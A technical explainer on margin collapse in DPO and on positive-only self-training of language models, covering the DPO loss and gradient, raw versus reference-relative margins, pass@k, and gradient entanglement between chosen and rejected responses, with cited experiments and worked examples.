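# Margin collapse in preference optimisation of language models, and why self-training on correct answers alone overfits to few solutions

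## Background: training a model on good answers, and on good and bad answers together

Margin collapse is a loose name for several failures in training large language models, all involving the gap between the probabilities a model gives to good and bad answers. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection. They then train it on far less material to give better answers, using either good answers alone or pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. Training on pairs can widen the gap while making both answers less probable. Training on correct answers alone can make wrong answers more probable along with the right ones, and can leave the model with only a few ways of solving a problem.

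### The probability of a response

At every position in a text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next position. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the draw concentrates on the most probable tokens.

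The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its number of tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, which is easier to compute with and to read than the product. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the 200-token response has a log-probability of −21.1 nats. A response is 2.7 times as probable as another if its log-probability is one nat higher,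 and about 22,000 times as probable if it is ten nats higher.

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest way to use this quantity. Developers collect prompts with responses they want and adjust the parameters in small steps so that the log-probability of those responses rises. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

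averaged over the dataset. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, use exactly this loss and count only the tokens of the response, leaving out those of the prompt. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its loss is 1.02 nats, and if training lifts the 0.5 to 0.7 the loss falls to 0.69. The formula has no term for any other response. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to one, whatever the wanted token gains, other tokens lose, but the loss contains no instruction about which of them should lose it.

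### Training on the model's own correct answers

Good solutions by human authors are expensive. In mathematics and programming, however, a short program can check an answer, so developers can let the model write the solutions and keep the ones that pass. The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample several solutions to every problem in a training set, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Compare the final answer of each solution with the known answer or, for code, run the unit tests.
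3. Keep the solutions that pass and throw the rest away.
4. Fine-tune on the kept solutions with the ordinary supervised loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

This is positive-only self-training. The check covers only the final answer, so a solution with a bad step can pass. How often this happens depends partly on how many answers are possible. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out that a matching number is strong evidence of sound reasoning, but a matching true-or-false answer is not.

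Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of the loop in *STaR*. They drew on expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a learner imitates a slower, stronger expert and, once improved, takes the expert's place. They gave a six-billion-parameter model a handful of worked examples and had it write one rationale, or chain of reasoning, for each question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. In every round they went back to the original model and trained it on the new collection, to avoid overfitting. On a test of commonsense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

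After some rounds of the loop, the model also stopped solving new problems, because the problems it failed on contributed nothing to training. As a remedy, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and deleted the hint from the training example. Singh and colleagues later tried this and found that it produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

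Rejection fine-tuning is a single pass through the loop with far more samples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions for each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and removed duplicates by comparing their equations. Their smallest model, LLaMA-7B, produced an average of 53 correct solutions per question, of which about five were distinct. Training on these raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The number of correct samples evidently did not reliably predict the gain from training, since the largest model, with 33 billion parameters, produced 89 correct solutions per question but fewer than three distinct ones, and gained nothing from training on them.

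ReST-EM, developed by Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returned to repeated rounds of training. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each programming problem. They kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they started each round from the base model. Repetition helped on MATH, where the model reached 41.9% after the third round, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples.

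Singh and colleagues also write the method as one formula. Training maximises the average of $r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the samples, where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The term for a wrong solution is therefore zero, so it neither raises nor lowers that solution's probability.

The method remains in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world tasks. Its developers ran a round of rejection fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, drawing four samples per query and using a second language model to grade both the reasoning and the answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline and reports that when the loop improves accuracy, it often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

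### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a better one (the chosen response, $y^+$) and a worse one (the rejected response, $y^-$). For chat and summarisation, people or a strong model compare two samples and pick the better one. For mathematics, self-training already produces both kinds of response, because the solutions it discards can serve as rejected responses. Hwang and colleagues matched each correct solution with the incorrect one whose text differed from it most.

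The older way to learn from such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this method's heavy computation and instability as the reasons people looked for alternatives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss, DPO.

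Their derivation is short. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For any given reward, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

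$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss in terms of the model itself:

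$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

again averaged over the dataset. The quantity $m$ is the reference-relative margin. It measures, in nats, how much further the chosen response stands above the rejected one than it did in the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

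Suppose training raises $m$ to 10 nats, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. Then $\beta m$ is 1, the sigmoid is 0.73 and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown 22,000-fold, and the loss has fallen by a little more than half.

How hard a pair pulls on the parameters follows from the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes:

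$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell^+-\nabla_\theta\,\ell^-\big]$$

Here $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the current model. The bracket contains a push up on the chosen response and an equal push down on the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the values are:

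| Reference-relative margin (nats) | Sigmoid | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model orders wrongly relative to the reference thus dominate training, while pairs with a wide margin contribute little. The weight never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss. With a larger $\beta$, the weight shrinks faster as the margin grows. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation, a margin of 10 nats reduces the weight to 0.007.

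When Rafailov and colleagues tried the same two pushes without the fading weight, the model ended up repeating a single word on summarisation. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the difference $m$, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable.

Most recipes for the strongest models no longer centre on DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as open models from late 2025 that still relied on DPO or a close variant. Lambert considers DPO a way to get a solid model, but not the best one.

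### Verifiable rewards, on-policy samples and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same automatic checks as self-training but also trains on wrong answers. The model samples answers, and a program gives each correct one a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. Each update makes the correct samples more probable and the wrong ones less probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a setup that keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the objective into a sum over correct samples and a sum over wrong ones, and note that the correct half alone resembles supervised fine-tuning. Some versions give wrong answers 0 instead of −1, but the common algorithms then subtract the average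 reward, so a wrong answer still has a negative weight whenever other samples are correct. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning, then uses reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then trains tool use, and ends with reinforcement learning from human preferences for open-ended answers that no program can mark.

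Samples are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model being trained. On-policy reinforcement learning draws new samples throughout training. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, which may include responses from other models. Even pairs that the model generated itself become off-policy as its parameters change. ReST-EM falls between the two because it draws new samples at the start of each round but none during the round.

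To compare the results of these methods, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Scoring a single batch of $k$ samples gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number $n$, counted the correct ones, $c$, and computed

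$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong.

Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. For large $k$, pass@$k$ mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at all, rather than how often it is right. One of the Codex problems had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which adds almost nothing to pass@1 but gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 samples. Similarly, a model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half scores 50% at any $k$. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem per sample scores lower at $k=1$, with 40%, but reaches 99% at $k=10$.

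Large values of $k$ make lucky guesses more likely, at least in mathematics, where a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read their base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. Guessing therefore does not explain their main result, that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models at $k=1$ but fell behind them when $k$ was large. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$ than its trained version did. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that their self-trained model beat its base model at every $k$ they tried, although the lead was typically widest at $k=1$.

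## What the margin measures, and four things called its collapse

In ordinary DPO, the margin on the training pairs usually widens. People use "margin collapse" for four different cases: the margin grows while the chosen response becomes less probable, the margin shrinks, it never becomes positive, or it becomes so wide that training on the pair nearly stops. Taken literally, the term misdescribes the first case. Part of the confusion is that there are several margins, and a single run can make one positive while another stays negative.

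### Raw, reference-relative and length-normalised margins

The raw margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both under the current model:

$$\delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

The raw margin $\delta_\theta$ is positive exactly when the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. The reference-relative margin in the DPO loss subtracts the reference model's raw margin, so $m=\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}}$. Since the reference model is frozen, the two margins change by the same number of nats during training, but they can have opposite signs. If the reference model's raw margin is −30 nats and training raises the raw margin by 15 nats, $m$ is +15 and the raw margin is −15.

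The length-normalised margin divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response before subtracting, which offsets the low log-probabilities of long responses. Liu and colleagues survey alternatives to DPO, including SLiC-HF, which penalises a raw margin below a fixed target, and RRHF, which penalises a negative length-normalised margin. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, measured both margins for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers by many language models. The chosen responses had an average log-probability of −361.5 nats and the rejected ones −461.1, a raw margin of 99.6 nats. The per-token averages were −1.140 and −1.927, a length-normalised margin of 0.79.

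Developers can compute any of these margins on held-out pairs, which the model has not trained on. The loss acts directly only on the training pairs, so a wide margin on those pairs does not guarantee a wide margin on others.

A DPO training log usually shows the reference-relative margin multiplied by $\beta$. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, calls this the reward margin and logs it beside the reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. A developer can't tell from either number whether the raw margin is positive. The log normally also contains the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and subtracting the rejected average from the chosen one gives the average raw margin.

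The four events look different in these quantities. The figures below are invented, and all are in nats:

| Event | Chosen response | Rejected response | Raw margin | Reference-relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The margin shrinks | −100 → −98 | −110 → −102 | 10 → 4 | 0 → −6 |
| It widens while both responses fall | −100 → −120 | −110 → −160 | 10 → 40 | 0 → 30 |
| It never opens | −130 → −128 | −100 → −113 | −30 → −15 | 0 → 15 |
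| It widens until the gradient vanishes | −100 → −90 | −110 → −180 | 10 → 90 | 0 → 80 |

Only the top row shows a literal collapse. Both responses have become more probable, but the rejected one's probability has grown faster, which can happen when a model trains on correct answers alone. The pair whose margin never opens would look healthy in most training logs because its reward margin is above zero and rising.

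### Both responses fall while the gap widens

A small experiment provides a clear example. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. These are the averages over the 100 pairs, where an epoch is one pass through the data:

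| Average, in nats | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Rejected response | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Raw margin | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

The chosen responses lost 61 nats of log-probability and the rejected ones 178, so the margin grew elevenfold. A loss of 61 nats makes a response about $10^{26}$ times less probable. A thousand epochs on 100 pairs is an extreme case, since developers rarely make more than a few passes over preference data, but more than half of the chosen responses' fall had happened by epoch 100. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M on the same dataset. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found a variation in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probability of its chosen responses rose slowly at first and then declined, while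 that of the rejected ones fell throughout.

It is less clear how much harm the fall does. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings for models that handle customer requests by calling software tools. One setting drove the score on banking tasks down to 0.01. The best guide for selecting among the trained versions was whether the chosen responses had become more probable than under the reference model. The margin and the accuracy were less informative. But Shen and colleagues saw both log-probabilities fall under a modified DPO loss, and their model's benchmark scores still improved. A chat prompt has many good answers besides the one in the dataset, so a fall in that answer's probability need not matter if another good answer becomes more probable.

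The difference in probability between the chosen and rejected responses can shrink while the log margin grows. Suppose the chosen response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the rejected one's from 0.1 to 0.001. The difference drops from 0.4 to 0.049, but the ratio rises from 5 to 50, so the log margin rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats.

Jian and colleagues state, as a corollary, that a DPO step never narrows the gap in plain probability between the chosen and rejected responses. This can fail when the gradients of the two responses point the same way. Suppose a model has one parameter, and a small increase in it raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.01 nats and that of the rejected response by 0.02. DPO increases the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it lowers the parameter, and both responses become less likely. A step of the same size takes the chosen response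 from 0.5 to 0.495 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.098. The log margin grows by 0.01 nats, but the plain gap narrows from 0.400 to 0.397. For responses of several hundred tokens, the plain gap hardly means anything because both probabilities are practically zero (−247 nats is about $10^{-107}$). It is mainly useful for answers of a word or two.

### A margin so wide that the gradient vanishes

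At large margins the gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is close to $e^{-\beta m}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 each additional 10 nats of margin divides it by about 2.7. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, gives a corresponding upper bound of $2M\beta e^{-\beta m}$ on the size of the whole gradient, where $M$ bounds the size of the gradient of a single response's log-probability.

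For any one pair this is the intended behaviour, since a pair that the model already separates well needs no more training. But it also means that a shrinking part of the dataset drives the later stages of training. Sasaki and Sato added up the gradient weight that each of 1,000 pairs received over a training run of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 10% of pairs with the most weight held 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three, which is a normal length of training.

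No finite margin minimises the DPO loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) concludes that when all annotators agree on a pair, the objective pushes the log-probability difference up without limit, and the model overfits to the chosen response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets contain only a single annotator's choice or the majority's. A pair on which people would have split 60 to 40 therefore enters the loss as if everyone had agreed.

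### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues also studied the raw margin. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which the model makes the chosen response at least as probable as the rejected one. Unlike the reward accuracy in a training log, this measure doesn't compare the model with its reference. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with preference labels, four open models scored between 40% and 42%, which is below chance. With length-normalised margins, they scored 53% or 54%. Length therefore explains part of the poor result, since the chosen response is usually longer.

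Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO corrects wrong rankings by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and tracking 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

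The explanation follows from the definition of $m$. If the reference model puts the rejected response $c$ nats above the chosen one, the raw margin turns positive only when $m$ exceeds $c$. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on the loss: the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, if the model initially prefers the rejected response by 10 nats, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the model prefers the chosen one. If it initially prefers the rejected response by 50 nats, the loss must fall to 0.007, and the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007 along the way. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, however strongly the model prefers the rejected response.

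*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the region where such pairs end up the "undesirable solution space". There the raw margin is negative but higher than the reference model's, so the loss has improved while the model still prefers the rejected response. The paper describes models as trapped there because the gradient weakens as the raw margin approaches zero. "Slowed" would be more accurate, since the weight on the gradient never reaches zero.

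They also show that reinforcement learning from human feedback can end in the same region even when it works perfectly. The optimal model has a raw margin of $\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between the two responses. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, training should add 10 nats, so a pair that starts at −30 should end at −20. A negative raw margin can therefore be the correct result of trading reward against drift. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by computing the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained model. That accuracy was typically above 90% for raw margins on AlpacaFarm, so the trade-off explains little of the shortfall there.

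Later attempts to improve on DPO have gone in opposite directions. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly and concentrates on those it already ranks correctly. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges chat answers. Yang and colleagues added a target to the loss that keeps the gradient strong when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.9% to 32.6%, each with a margin of error of about two points. If giving wrongly ranked pairs less weight and giving them more can both help, benchmark gains are weak evidence of whether the rankings matter. Chen and colleagues had already found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, but that accuracy later keeps rising while win rate falls.

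### When the log margin itself shrinks

A small DPO step on a single pair widens that pair's own log margin, so a margin shrinks only if something else interferes. The obvious candidate is the rest of the training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares one step on a single pair with one step on a whole set of pairs. The single-pair step raised the probability of the chosen response and of a response similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected response, and barely changed that of unrelated responses. The step on the whole set made many of the chosen responses less probable, which the paper attributes to similarities between responses in different pairs. The paper reports probabilities rather than margins, so it does not show whether any margin shrank.

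*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy case in which DPO lowers a margin it should raise. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Of 60 comparisons, 50 are between A and C. Raising $\theta$ widens the margin of A over C, which fits those 50, but it narrows the margin of B over A twice as fast. DPO settles at $\theta=0.40$, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. Compared with equal probabilities, the margin of B over A has dropped from 0 to −0.8 nats, and B, the best response, has become the least likely. With ten comparisons of each kind, B is the most likely at 0.48, but A, at 0.21, ends up below C, at 0.31, because one parameter cannot satisfy all three comparisons.

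A large network has far more freedom, and there is less evidence about how it behaves. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, the model went from ranking some training pairs correctly to ranking them incorrectly, so their log margins must have shrunk. No one seems to have measured how much of this is due to interference between pairs.

In the same run, the validation loss on held-out pairs reached a minimum and then rose. The loss on a pair falls whenever its margin grows, so a rising average means that at least some held-out margins were shrinking. The average held-out margin may still have grown, because a few badly wrong pairs can raise the average loss more than many small improvements lower it. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the reward implied by a DPO model carried over to new kinds of data much less well than a separately trained reward model. Neither finding measures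 the held-out margin in nats.

When DPO is repeated in rounds, the preference pairs can change from one round to the next. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and starts again. Many iterative schemes also replace the reference model with the latest version at every round. This resets the reference-relative margin to zero, which can look like a collapse in a log but only reflects the change of reference model.

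Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the network's internal representations of the two grew more alike. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations, and conclude that the training signal vanishes as the answers converge. The loss gradient would then vanish even though the weight multiplying this difference is still one half, because the two responses' gradients cancel. But the constant depends on the pair and may be large, so the bound alone does not show that the loss gradient was small in their runs.

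Their measurements concern judged quality and similarity, not log-probabilities. Shen and colleagues came closest to measuring the log margin when they compared the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that the Mistral model had written itself. On the model's own answers, the average log-probability was −107.8 nats for the chosen and −110.4 for the rejected, a raw margin of 2.6, compared with 99.6 on the UltraFeedback pairs. Per token the difference was 0.003. A small margin is expected because two samples from one model have the same log-probability on average, and only the judge's choice between them can create a gap. The small margin did no obvious damage. With the same ranking model choosing the pairs, training on self-written answers gave a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 16.4% with the UltraFeedback answers. They took this measurement once, and nobody seems to have tracked the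 log margin of fresh pairs from round to round.

The two groups also disagree about how similar answers affect training. Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing a model to separate two nearly identical, highly probable responses makes the gradient too large, and that this is why their model's answers grew longer. Wang and colleagues think the gradient becomes too small. They replaced rejected answers with the original model's whenever those scored lower, and chosen answers with a further-trained version's whenever those scored higher. Two rounds of this gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. The change widens the difference in quality, but it also brings in better chosen answers, so the gain does not show that a vanishing gradient was the problem.

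## Why the chosen and rejected responses rise and fall together

The same parameters determine the probabilities of both responses in a preference pair, so a training step that changes one probability usually changes the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, and derive the conditions under which a DPO step makes the chosen response less probable.

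### One training step on one pair

Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Each is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the two, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

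For a small step, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log-probability as a straight line over the length of the step. It gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(g^+\!\cdot g^--\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

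The squared lengths are the effects that DPO should have, a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. The inner product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is the entanglement. When it is positive, pushing the rejected response down also pulls the chosen one down, and pushing the chosen response up also lifts the rejected one. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin:

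$$\Delta m\approx C\,\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to this order of approximation a step never narrows the margin of the pair it trains on. What happens to each response separately depends on the size of the inner product:

| Outcome | Condition on $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Example: $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
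|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Below both squared lengths | 4, 9, 3 | +1C | −6C | +7C |
| Both fall | Above the chosen's, below the rejected's | 4, 9, 5 | −1C | −4C | +3C |
| Both rise | Above the rejected's, below the chosen's | 9, 4, 5 | +4C | +1C | +3C |

The first two rows differ only in the inner product of the gradients, and raising it from 3 to 5 turns a small gain for the chosen response into a loss. A fourth outcome, in which the chosen response falls and the rejected one rises, is impossible. It would require an inner product larger than both squared lengths, but an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, which lies between the two squares.

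Equivalently, the chosen response falls when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert/\lVert g^-\rVert$. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle row, the lengths are 2 and 3, so the threshold is 0.67, and the chosen response falls because the cosine is 0.83. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, it cannot fall. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the longer one. A likely reason is that the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the token is less probable, and the rejected response contains more improbable tokens as training pushes it down.

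The same algebra applies to other losses, which weight the two gradients differently. Training on correct answers alone sets the weight on $g^-$ to zero, so the log-probability of a wrong answer changes by $C\,g^+\!\cdot g^-$.

### Large steps and other pairs

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives the equations in the limit of infinitely small steps, where they are exact, but real training takes finite steps. A large step can move the parameters to a point where the gradients are different, and then even the margin of the trained pair may shrink. Most developers also use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter and averages it over past steps, so the parameters do not move exactly along $g^+-g^-$.

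The other omission is probably larger. A model trains on thousands of pairs, and each of them moves the parameters. For pair $i$ in a batch, the change in the chosen response is

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)\approx\sum_j C_j\;g_i^+\!\cdot(g_j^+-g_j^-)$$

and the single-pair equation keeps only the term with $j=i$. The margin of pair $i$ likewise changes by a sum of inner products between $g_i^+-g_i^-$ and the corresponding difference for every pair $j$. Its own term cannot be negative, but the others can be, which is how some margins shrink while the average loss falls.

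### Why two answers to one question have similar gradients

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The inner product of two responses' gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response, and some terms can be positive and others negative.

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO works as intended when each answer is a single token, for a model in which only the last layer trains and $M$ candidate tokens start out equally probable. If $h$ is the input to the last layer, the inner product of the two answers' gradients is $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, and both squared lengths are $(M-1)\lVert h\rVert^2/M$. Substituting these values into the equations shows that the chosen token gains $C\lVert h\rVert^2$ and the rejected one loses the same amount. The inner product is negative because the two tokens compete for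 the same position.

In longer answers, the chosen and rejected responses share most of their words. Suppose the chosen response is "She has 7 apples left at the end of the day" and the rejected one has 8 instead of 7. The words "She has" follow the same text in both, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g^+-g^-$. At the number, the two tokens compete as in the single-token case. The words after the number are the same in both responses but follow slightly different text, so their gradients are similar but don't cancel completely.

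The part of the update that doesn't cancel can lower the probability of the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues show this under two assumptions: that the shared words are more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, and that an update shifts the logits at a given position equally in both responses. Suppose the next word has two candidates, and the model gives the shared word a probability of 0.9 after the right token, "7", and 0.6 after the wrong one, "8". DPO pushes the shared word up in the first context and down in the second, and the downward push is stronger because the word is less probable there. The net effect is that its log-probability falls by 0.06C in the chosen response and by 0.24C in the rejected one. If "7" and "8" start at 0.5 each, the chosen response gains 1C at the number, and 17 such shared words afterwards are enough to cancel that gain. A mathematical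 solution with one wrong step can have hundreds of shared tokens after that step.

To test this, they trained GPT-2 small, after ordinary fine-tuning, to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected one the opposite, in several styles:

| Chosen response | Log-probability of the chosen response | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
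| "Positive." | Rose | Soon turned negative |
| "Positive sentiment." | Fell | Positive |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further | Positive and higher |

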